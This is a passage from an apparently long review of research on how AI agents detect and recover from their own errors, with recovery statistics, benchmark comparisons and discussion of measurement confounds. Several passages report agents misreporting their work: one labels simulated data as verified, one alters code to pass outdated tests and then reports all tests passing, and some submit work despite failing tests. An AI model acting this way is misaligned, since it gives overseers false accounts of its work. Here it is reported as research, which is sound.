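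Retries do provide evidence when failures are random. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a set of tools in which timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on half of all retries, while other faults never clear. An agent unsure whether a fault is temporary could use the formula above, with "temporary" in place of "sound". But in the same setup, a query that returns incomplete data does so again on a retry, so getting the same answer twice from one source doesn't confirm that the answer is right.

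### Agent versions of the human measures

Most of the measures that psychologists use have an agent counterpart, although none carries over exactly.

| Measure in people | Counterpart in agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before the next action | An error message gives the model more to write about |
| Attention to the task | Checks per step, such as running tests or rereading a file | Checks become more common late in a task |
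| Repeating a wrong response | Share of failed calls that the agent sends again unchanged | A repeat is correct after a temporary fault |
| Changing the rule in card sorting | Share of failures followed by a different approach | Researchers must define "different" |
| Accuracy after an error | Share of correct steps after an error | Later steps may inherit the damage |

Tokens are a better measure of slowing than seconds, because time also depends on the hardware and how busy it is. But a higher token count shows only that the model wrote more. In *EEG Dynamics of Error Processing and Associated Behavioral Adjustments in Preschool Children*, children slowed down after errors but were no more accurate, with median accuracy of 83.6% after an error and 83.5% after a correct response. Within individual children, however, accuracy was higher after the errors followed by the most slowing. An average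 difference near zero can hide such a relationship, so it helps to compare tokens and accuracy error by error as well as on average.

Some behaviours are hard to classify reliably. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loops and drifting from the goal, and the models chose the same category for only 67% of the runs. They agreed on 94% when they judged whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Counts that a program can make are more reliable. For instance, Chen and colleagues count a call as an exact repeat only if the tool and its arguments are identical.

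The basic comparison is the same as for people:

adjustment = average after an error − average after matched steps without an error

Comparing trials before and after errors without matching them for difficulty can inflate estimates of how much people slow down. *Unbiased post-error slowing in interference tasks* (Derrfuss, Danielmeier and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an invented example. A person takes 1,000 milliseconds on easy trials and 1,200 on hard ones, and slows down by exactly 100 milliseconds after an error. Of the trials before errors, 15 are easy and 5 are hard. Of the trials after errors, 10 are easy and 10 are hard. The average is 1,050 milliseconds before errors and 1,200 after, so the slowing appears to be 150. Calculating the slowing separately for easy and hard trials, then averaging the two results, gives the true 100. In real data from 353 people, imbalances like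 this inflated the two standard estimates of slowing by 37% and 42%.

An agent's steps vary far more than flanker trials do. Interpreting a failed test, for example, may take much more reasoning than reading a file. A fair comparison would match steps by the kind of action, the task, the model, the harness, the step number and the length of the context.

Researchers also have to decide how many steps to examine after an error. In *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments*, an error had a clear effect on people's accuracy over the next five trials but not on the next trial alone. With agents, researchers must also choose where to start counting. A study of whether agents become more careful should start when the error becomes visible, which in the website example is step 23, when the agent first received an error message. Counting from step 2, when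 the error occurred, would instead measure how much the wrong folder damaged later work.

### Why run length misleads

One shortcut is to compare whole runs. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, which could mean that agents waste steps after going wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. Between them, the agents used 14 models and 8 harnesses, and nearly all attempted the same 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects.

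When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones, the failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and every agent also took more steps on those. To account for this, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On these tasks, successful agents took more steps on average than unsuccessful ones (44.0 compared with 39.6), and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

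Both results can hold even if run length has no effect on success, as an invented example shows:

| | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy tasks | 40 steps each, solves 9 | 30 steps each, solves 7 |
| 10 hard tasks | 60 steps each, solves 6 | 50 steps each, solves 2 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones, at 56 steps versus 48 for the careful agent and 45 versus 34 for the quick one. When the runs are grouped by task difficulty instead, the successful runs are longer, averaging 36 steps versus 33 on easy tasks and 58 versus 53 on hard ones. Run length in this example depends only on the agent and the task, so making the quick agent work longer might not help it.

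Comparing agents on the same task controls for task difficulty but not for differences between agents. A stronger model may both run more tests and write better code. To separate the effect of testing from the strength of the model, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same task many times, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

Length is also a poor measure of what an agent did in a run. On one task, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The GPT-4 agent edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. To capture such differences, Mehtiyev and Assunção labelled each action with its result. For example, an edit with a syntax error got a different label from a clean edit.

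Among the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on checking (0.50). Model strength could explain part of both correlations, and one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no checking.

The share of its steps that an agent spent on checking also hardly changed with the size of the required fix, and Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents use fixed strategies. But fix size is a weak measure of difficulty, since twelve tasks needed at most ten changed lines in a single file, yet none of the 19 agents solved any of them. An agent that uses the same strategy on every task could still change its behaviour after an error within a task.

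### Growing contexts and runs that end early

A step that follows an agent's third error is usually later in the run than one that follows its first, so the model has more text to read. If long contexts reduce accuracy by themselves, accuracy will seem to fall because of the errors. Comparing steps at similar context lengths reduces this problem.

Runs that end early create a different bias. In ScrambleToolBench, GPT-5.4 called tools by outdated names 0.83 times per task when names moved around. When Toh and colleagues added random timeouts and deadlines, the figure fell to 0.65. They attribute the fall to GPT-5.4 giving up sooner, though it could be mistaken for faster adaptation. Counting only successful runs can also mislead. In the version with scrambled but stable names, GPT-5.4 averaged 86 actions per completed episode and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 116, but GPT-5.4 completed only 2 of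 20 episodes, while Claude completed all 20.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study at different times, offers a partial solution. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to runs of up to 20 steps that end when the agent makes a certain claim. The quantity of interest is the hazard h(t), the probability that the run ends at step t if it has not ended before. The model is:

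log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + βX

Here α_t is a separate baseline for each step, X describes the conditions of the run, and β gives their effect. A run that reaches step 20 counts as not having ended, so it still contributes information about all 20 steps. To study errors, a researcher could let X record whether the previous step was an error, and model another event instead of the end of the run, such as the first change of strategy. The researcher would then compare each step only with the same step in other runs still under way. This doesn't fully remove the bias, because the agents that quit may differ from those that continue.

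### Observing errors and planting them

Observational studies use the errors that agents make on their own, so they can show which errors occur and how often, but they provide weaker evidence about causes. Duan and colleagues, for example, looked at pairs of errors within a run to see whether recovering from one helps an agent recover from a later one. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. The agents may have reused what they had learned, but, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge, some types of error are easier to fix than others. An agent will tend to recover from both errors of an easy type even if it learns nothing from the first.

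To test directly whether one error makes the next more likely, a researcher can copy a run at some point, put an error into one copy, and let the agent continue from both. The task, the model and the step number are then the same in both copies. Each copy needs several continuations because models choose their words partly at random.

Many planted errors exist only as text, with no files or database behind them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) also manipulated the agent's working environment. They paused agents in AppWorld just after a change to a database, then independently varied whether the history reported that the change had succeeded and whether the database contained it. This separates the effect of reading about a failure from the effect of working with its consequences. A report of success helped agents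 when it was true and hurt them when it was false.

Adding text to an agent's history can change its behaviour, whatever the text says, so in another experiment Pakhomov and colleagues compared a note correcting an error with an equally long note with no useful information. Matching lengths in the same way would keep context length from distorting a comparison between histories with and without an error.

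Researchers can also plant faults in the tools. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues give every model the same fault at a chosen point in the task, and also run the task without the fault. They calculate the recovery rate only from runs that encountered the fault. This restriction matters because some runs never do. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault in 118 of 2,100 runs. Because a broken tool is not the agent's own mistake, these tests measure how agents handle tool failures more than how they handle their own mistakes.

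Models may treat a planted mistake differently from one of their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they can correct the same errors if these appear to come from elsewhere. An experiment's result may therefore depend on where in the context the researcher puts the error. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a model could sometimes tell that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Asking models whether they noticed a change is an unreliable test, because *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that they tend to answer yes.

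Even realistic planted errors can be poor substitutes for natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to spot planted mistakes in multiplication. One model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of the errors that a near-identical model had made naturally. The method for generating planted errors could nevertheless reproduce 99% of a sample of the natural ones. Training on planted errors probably widened the gap in recognition.

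Experiments can start from real errors instead. For their experiment with notes, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value without being prompted to. Different models then took over, so the experiment shows how a model responds to another model's mistake. Letting the original model continue, with and without its error, would come closer to measuring how a model adjusts after its own mistake.

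## How often do agents notice and recover from their errors?

Published recovery rates for agents range from under 20% to about 65%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Some include every small slip in an ordinary run, while others include only errors that caused a task to fail. Some count a recovery only if the agent both fixes the error and finishes the task.

### Errors in ordinary runs

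Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs from two public collections. In 986 of the runs, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 operated desktop software for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. The agents made all the errors by themselves, and nobody warned them.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated each run separately. For each error, they recorded where it began, where the agent recognised it, and what would have to be true of a later state for the error to count as gone. Three researchers then checked every label. Where the two models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced their decisions.

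Agents recovered from 659 of the 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 web errors (32.8%). The web tasks also used a different model and harness, so this difference doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to recover from. The web records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators could not confirm recoveries visible only on the page.

Successful recoveries were usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it. In 73.3% of the desktop recoveries with a clear point of recognition, they fixed the error within two more steps. The slowest recovery took 78 steps. These medians exclude errors that agents never fixed, which made up 45% of the desktop total. If those errors were counted as lasting indefinitely, the median desktop error would last longer than about 90% of the desktop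 recoveries.

The three desktop models differed in how many errors they made as well as in how many they fixed:

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Errors left per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors uncorrected per run because it made fewer errors. The newer of the two Claude models left two thirds fewer errors uncorrected per run than the older one, because it made about half as many errors and fixed a larger share of them.

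Differences in the tasks don't seem to explain the gap between the Claude models. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. However, the models made different errors on those tasks, so these rates don't measure how they handle the same mistake.

The models also often succeeded on different tasks. Among the shared tasks on which at least one model fixed all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and exactly one did so on 52.9%. Each model ran each task only once, so some of that variation is probably chance.

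### Does one recovery help with the next?

Agents recovered more often from a later error when it was of the same type as an earlier one they had recovered from in that run, which is the closest thing in these data to learning from a mistake. Duan and colleagues paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every error that began later in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors in the 200 pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, compared with 47.5% in the 413 pairs with errors of different types.

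As noted earlier, agents may simply find some types of error easier to fix. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that there are two equally common types of error, that agents fix 90% of the easy type and 30% of the hard type, and that an earlier recovery never helps. Every pair has to begin with a recovery, so the first error is of the easy type in 75% of pairs (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). The chance of recovering from the later error is then:

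same type: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%

different type: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 45%

These numbers are close to the real ones, although the agents in the example learn nothing. The gap would be smaller with more than two types of error, so differences in difficulty may not explain all of the real gap, but they could explain a large part of it.

The method of counting pairs may exaggerate the effect further, because annotators count a new error each time an agent repeats one it has already fixed. An agent that makes the same error five times and fixes it each time contributes ten pairs, all of them successes. Such an agent clearly hasn't learned to avoid the error, though it may have learned how to fix it.

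Duan and colleagues also compared recovery speed. Among pairs in which the agent recovered from both errors, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. This measure counts ties as evidence of learning, and ties must be common because so many recoveries take only a step or two. If 59% of the same-type pairs were ties and the rest were evenly split between faster and slower recoveries, the result would be about 79% even with no overall gain in speed.

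A better test would measure whether one model fixes one type of error more often after an earlier recovery than on the error's first occurrence. Until someone runs that test, the 76.0% figure is weak evidence that agents learn within a run.

### Fixing errors and finishing tasks

Agents were no more likely to complete a task when they recovered from only some of their errors than when they recovered from none. Among 727 runs with errors, they completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

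One explanation is that a single remaining error is often enough to fail a task. Another is that partially recovered runs probably had harder tasks, since a run must have at least two errors to count as a partial recovery.

Agents succeeded in 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error that the annotators had found. When they failed despite this, they may have run out of steps or made errors that the annotators missed. A fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so some of the errors did not affect the result.

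### Predicting which errors an agent will fix

If a supervising system could predict whether an agent would recover from an error as soon as it occurred, it could help only when the agent needed it. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which makes this prediction from the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error.

ReCoF combines small classifiers with a language model. The classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, score the text and screenshots. The language model separately assesses the situation and predicts whether the agent will recover. A final formula then weights the classifiers' scores according to that prediction.

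The test set contained 238 errors from tasks that the classifiers had not trained on. The first three columns of numbers below give the share of correct predictions:

| Model doing the task | Always predicting recovery | Language model alone | ReCoF | Share of unfixed errors that ReCoF caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 76% | 77% | 64% |
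| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 67% | 77% | 59% |

The information available at the time of an error helps predict recovery, but ReCoF still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that agents never fixed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was barely more accurate than the language model alone. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers gave it the step that contained the error. They did not test whether intervening based on its predictions would help.

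### Noticing an error and acting on it

In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, there was evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the agent first made the error. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

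An agent, a tool or a separate checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. In another 14, an agent voiced doubt but no action followed. Wang and colleagues counted a response, usually a new plan or another try, in 34 runs. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agents later got stuck in a similar way.

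It is less surprising that no response worked given that the sample included only failed runs. If an agent had fully removed its error, the run would have been more likely to succeed and so less likely to be included. The labels also came from a language model, Claude. Its label for the step where the error began was within one step of a human label in 59% of 88 runs, but Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for its labels of evidence and responses. Nearly all of the runs involved teams of agents, where one agent may hold evidence that another needs. The runs come from collections that appeared in 2025, so the models are old by late-2026 standards.

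Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Two people independently marked the first serious mistake in each run, if there was one. They counted only decisions that were wrong on the evidence available at the time and that took the agent off any path to a solution. About 1,120 runs contained such a mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of these, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake.

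Acknowledging a mistake made almost no difference to success within each kind of task. Agents solved 76% of bug-fixing tasks whether or not they acknowledged the mistake. In terminal tasks, they solved 18% when they acknowledged it and 16% when they did not. Combining the two kinds of task would make acknowledging mistakes look harmful, because agents did so mostly in terminal tasks, where they seldom recovered either way.

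Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. In bug fixing, a failing test can lead an agent to correct its code even if it never identifies the original mistake, and a passing test can confirm the fix. Terminal tasks often provide neither kind of feedback. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their mistakes in only about one run in seven.

Noticing errors may still help agents recover, despite these results. Agents may notice the most damaging mistakes more easily, which would hide a benefit. Rahman and colleagues also describe the recovery results as directional, and they relied on language models to judge whether an agent had noticed. The results are compatible with the Terminal-Bench study described earlier, in which agents responded to warning signs far more often in successful runs than in failed ones. That study counted responses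 made while there was still time, whereas an agent can acknowledge a mistake too late or do nothing about it.

The bug-fixing and terminal runs used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer models also had difficulty finding these mistakes when they read the finished runs. The best of the six models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified the exact step of the mistake in 26.8% of failed bug-fixing runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs.

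### Starting from a failed attempt

Another way to measure recovery is to start agents in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. Letta, a company that builds agents, did this in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (August 2025). It had GPT-4o mini, a small model, attempt Terminal-Bench tasks and kept the attempts that failed. Five stronger models then took over, with the files as GPT-4o mini had left them and a record of what it had done.

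The five models averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark and 11.2% when they took over a failed attempt. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest from a fresh start, at 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery despite scoring 20.2% from a fresh start. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks.

The recovery test leaves out tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve, so the fall in the average overstates how much the failed attempts hurt performance. If GPT-4o mini had solved 10% of the tasks, and the stronger models could always solve those too, the stronger models would average 18% on the remaining tasks even from a fresh start. The changes in ranking are harder to explain this way, although a different choice of tasks can also reorder models with similar scores.

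A second comparison avoids this problem by giving the models different information about the same failed attempts. They did best when they received only the altered files, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record, even though it showed what GPT-4o mini had tried.

Agents also handle their own failures poorly. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks and located the error that caused each failure. They fixed any unrelated earlier mistakes, then restarted the agents between 0 and 25 steps after the error without telling them anything was wrong. The six agents included GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

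No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors from any starting point. Even with three tries, no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a set of shorter tasks from a fresh start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. The difficulty was partly that errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident. The harness showed the agents only the last 20 screenshots, so the screenshot of the original mistake was sometimes no longer available by the time of the restart.

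These rates are much lower than the 54.8% for desktop errors in ordinary runs, but the samples are very different. Duan and colleagues included slips that an agent corrected two steps later. Hu and colleagues included only errors that had already made an agent fail once, and they counted a success only if the agent then finished the whole task.

Recovery rates are lower under an even stricter standard. Dokme and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, starting each test just after a natural error. Without help, the best model recovered completely in only 16% of cases. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, leaving other data intact and finishing the task. In customer service tasks, the agent also had to follow company policy and tell the user about the mistake. Only 57 of the 129 errors had a known fix, so even a perfect agent might have scored far below 100%.

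In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the narrower skill of returning to the state before an error. They took successful runs on desktop software, had a model deliberately take a wrong action, and let the agent continue. They then replayed the rest of the original run to check whether it still worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely restored the earlier state without being told to, and EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to go back raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents had some ability to do it but rarely used it. Agents can also recover without going back, for example by typing the right number over a wrong one in a spreadsheet.

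### Are newer models better at recovering?

Older models often failed by repeating the same action. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sorted failed runs by their main cause. Repeating a failed action accounted for more than a third of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent, but only 2 of 32 failures by an agent using o1, a later model.

METR took this as evidence that models had become better at adapting to their mistakes. The samples are small, and they show only why runs failed, not how often agents recovered. Each failure also counted in only one category, so a fall in one category's share meant a rise in others. Giving up too early accounted for half of the o1 failures and a quarter of the GPT-4 failures. METR notes that o1 may have failed on harder tasks.

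Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a comparison that includes newer models supports the same conclusion. *GTAGym* (2026) had six models play a video game and identified the first relevant error in 565 of 900 runs. Two GPT models, Astra and Sol, were making progress again within ten decisions after 65.7% and 49.3% of these errors, respectively. The other four did so after 21.6% to 25.6%.

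Most errors in the game were control errors, such as steering too far or for too long. A player who leaves the road can see the problem at once and steer back, but an agent that saves a wrong value in a database may see nothing unusual. The result therefore shows that some recent models recover well from visible errors, and it does not conflict with the low rates for hidden ones.

Exact rates from 2025 are probably out of date for the newest models. The best fresh-start score in Letta's test was 34.8%. By June 2026, GPT 5.5 had scored 73.2% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard, which uses a later version of the benchmark than Letta used. But better models also take on harder tasks, where they can make new errors. The best scores Terminal-Bench reports on version 3.0 are again about 34%, from GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

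## Do agents become more careful after an error, and does their checking work?

Researchers have good evidence on how often agents check their finished work and how often those checks find a mistake, but little direct evidence on whether agents reason or check more right after an error.

One comparison comes fairly close to testing this. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents requests to change software projects, then ran hidden tests on the results. They sampled 300 requests that agents had completed correctly and 300 that agents had wrongly reported as complete. Agents saw a test fail in 77% of the wrongly reported requests and 62% of the correctly completed ones, and wrote their own tests in 22% and 10%, respectively.

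This pattern could arise because agents test more after a failed test, or because some requests are harder than others. A hard request leads to more failed tests, more test writing and more wrong results. The counts also don't show whether an agent wrote its tests before or after it saw a failure.

### Longer reasoning on failed problems

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The main task was visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The models wrote roughly twice as much reasoning on puzzles they got wrong as on puzzles they got right.

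Much of that gap came from difficulty, since hard puzzles take longer and cause more failures. On the same puzzle, the models' failed attempts were still about 26% longer than their successful ones. The data contained only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so this figure compares different models. People's successful attempts, in contrast, took about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. Results were similar for a set of intuitive reasoning questions but mixed for a task about relations between objects.

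These tests measured how much effort models spent while making an error, not whether they were more careful afterwards. The models wrote their reasoning before answering and never learned whether the answer was right. This is like a person taking a long time to give a wrong answer to a hard question, whereas post-error slowing means taking longer over the next response. An agent could reason at length about a command that fails, read the error message, and issue its next command with no extra thought.

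More reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean better checking. On the visual puzzles, failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length. On the relational task, failed attempts contained more repetition.

### How often checks find a wrong solution

An agent that ends with a correct solution may have got it right the first time or found and fixed a mistake. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, separated these cases by looking at the first complete solution in each run. They tested ten models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task. All the models used the same simple harness, whose basic instructions did not tell them to check their work.

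Three language models read each run and identified the command after which the agent first had a solution it could have submitted. To test whether that solution was correct before the agent checked it, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. The replay gave a valid result in 98% of cases. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, the three language models were correct about 77% to 87% of the time.

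In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its first complete proof was wrong. The agent ran Coq, which reported the faulty line. The agent then corrected the proof and ran Coq again without an error. In the study, this counts as a check, a detected error and a successful repair.

| Measure | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
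| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Checks exposed an error in a wrong solution | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Agent repaired an error that its checks had exposed | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
| Checks found no error in a correct solution | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |

Multiplying the average detection rate (0.614) by the average repair rate (0.494) suggests that agents detected and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong solutions. This figure is rough because the averages combine very different models. Calculated separately for each model, the share is 16% for Qwen3.5-9B and 41% for Claude Opus 4.8, with an average of 29% across models.

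The models that were best at repairing their errors were not the best at detecting them. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75% of those, while Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% and repaired 24% of those. Weaker models probably make more obvious mistakes, such as writing programs that don't run, so the errors in a strong model's first solution are harder to find.

The 30% figure also understates how many wrong solutions agents eventually fix, because detection counts only the checks before the agent's first repair. GPT-5.5 had a correct solution in 49% of cases at its first complete attempt and 79% at the end. That gain is equivalent to fixing about 58% of its wrong solutions, whereas multiplying its detection and repair rates gives 37%. Some of the difference probably comes from errors that the agent found later, and the two accuracy figures also cover slightly different sets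 of runs.

A passed check is weak evidence that a solution is correct. About 32% of first solutions were correct, and 90% of those passed the agent's checks. Of the 68% that were wrong, about 39% also passed. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability correct after passing = (0.32 × 0.90) / (0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.39) ≈ 0.52

Solutions that passed the agent's own checks were correct about 52% of the time, compared with about 32% for solutions overall. Reported errors were much more reliable, as the solution was wrong in 93% of those cases.

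Agents check nearly every solution, so an error can hardly make them more likely to check. It could make them check more thoroughly, but measuring whether they checked at all would not show that.

### Why agents' own tests miss errors

The proof assistant Coq can reject a proof that the agent thinks is correct, because its checks don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Agents often have to write their own tests instead, and these can contain the same mistake as the work they are meant to check.

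In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code for engineering simulations, such as calculating how a plate bends under a load. In 73% of the runs, the agent's tests covered too few of the relevant conditions. In 70%, the agent relied on general consistency checks, which wrong code can also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. A run could have more than one of these problems. The exact shares are uncertain because the three language models that classified the runs disagreed on 145 of them, and a fourth model decided those cases.

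Writing correct code and writing good tests also seem to be partly separate skills. In another part of the study, models wrote code and tests without being able to run anything. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87% of trials, but only 50% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both.

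Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a separate agent that could run the code but not read it. The best pairing had an estimated 89% chance of solving a task three times out of three, compared with at most 79% for agents working alone. The pairing used different models from the agents working alone, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the roles.

### Twenty requests in a row

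An unnoticed mistake matters more when later work depends on it. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, BOBA-Bench, each agent works through a chain of 20 requests on one software project. The benchmark has 280 chains from 140 real Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results and doesn't know that the requests form a chain.

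A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. The ten agents completed 51% of chains on average:

| Model | Chains completed | Chains completed with no mistake on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 28% |

The agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests, but these failures add up over 20 requests. The formula p^t predicts the share of chains that are still flawless after t requests to within three percentage points, where p is the model's average chance of getting a request right when the chain has no mistakes so far. This fit concerns only the first mistake in each chain, so it can't be used to tell whether one mistake leads to another.

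The agents ran tests in 97% of requests, so a lack of testing does not explain most failures. Of the submissions that failed the hidden tests, 59% followed a test run with no failures. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so a passing run was almost no evidence that the agent had done what the request asked.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 added a way to turn a function into a command by putting a label above it. The next request was to let programmers combine several labels. Working in a fresh conversation, the agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the labels dated only from the latest change, which was its own, and concluded that it could redesign them. The 41 tests it could see for that part of the program passed, but a label used on its own no longer worked, and two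 hidden tests from the previous request failed for the rest of the chain.

In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, everything the agent had just added worked, but it had broken older behaviour. An agent that tests only what it has just written cannot catch these errors.

Sometimes an agent's checks caused the error. When Claude Fable 5 ran the tests, two outdated ones failed because an earlier request had deliberately changed the behaviour they checked. The agent noted that the failures were outside its task but changed the code to make both tests pass, which undid part of two earlier requests. It then reported that all 87 tests passed. The hidden tests passed again three requests later, so the damage in this case was temporary.

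In other cases, agents submitted work despite a warning. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong requests in the sample described earlier, a test that failed in the hidden check had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still reported as failing the last time the agent mentioned it.

### Do mistakes act through the code or through memory?

Requests that follow a mistake fail more often, but they may also be harder. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the original developers' correct code.

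| Model | Next request failed after an unnoticed mistake | Same request failed from correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 6% |

These figures count only failures of the new request's own tests, not failures carried over from the earlier mistake. The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are large enough to suggest that the mistake itself caused much of the harm.

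In this experiment, agents that had made a mistake continued in the same conversation, so their memory of the earlier work could also have affected them. Another comparison gave agents the same broken code in a fresh conversation. Failure rates barely changed for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, and rose by about four percentage points for Claude Fable 5. Since removing the earlier conversation did not help, the harm seems to have come mainly from the code. In the benchmark itself, every request opens a fresh conversation, so an earlier mistake can affect later work only through the code.

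Remembering the earlier work doesn't seem to make agents notice their mistakes either. In *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents extended a software feature in 2 to 10 stages within one continuous session. As in BOBA-Bench, the agents never learned whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error.

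The agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failed stage and 70.2% of those that followed a successful one. Some of this gap is probably due to difficult features and weaker agents, which make failures more common at every stage. But an agent has no reason to become more careful after an error it has not noticed.

### Reviewing finished code
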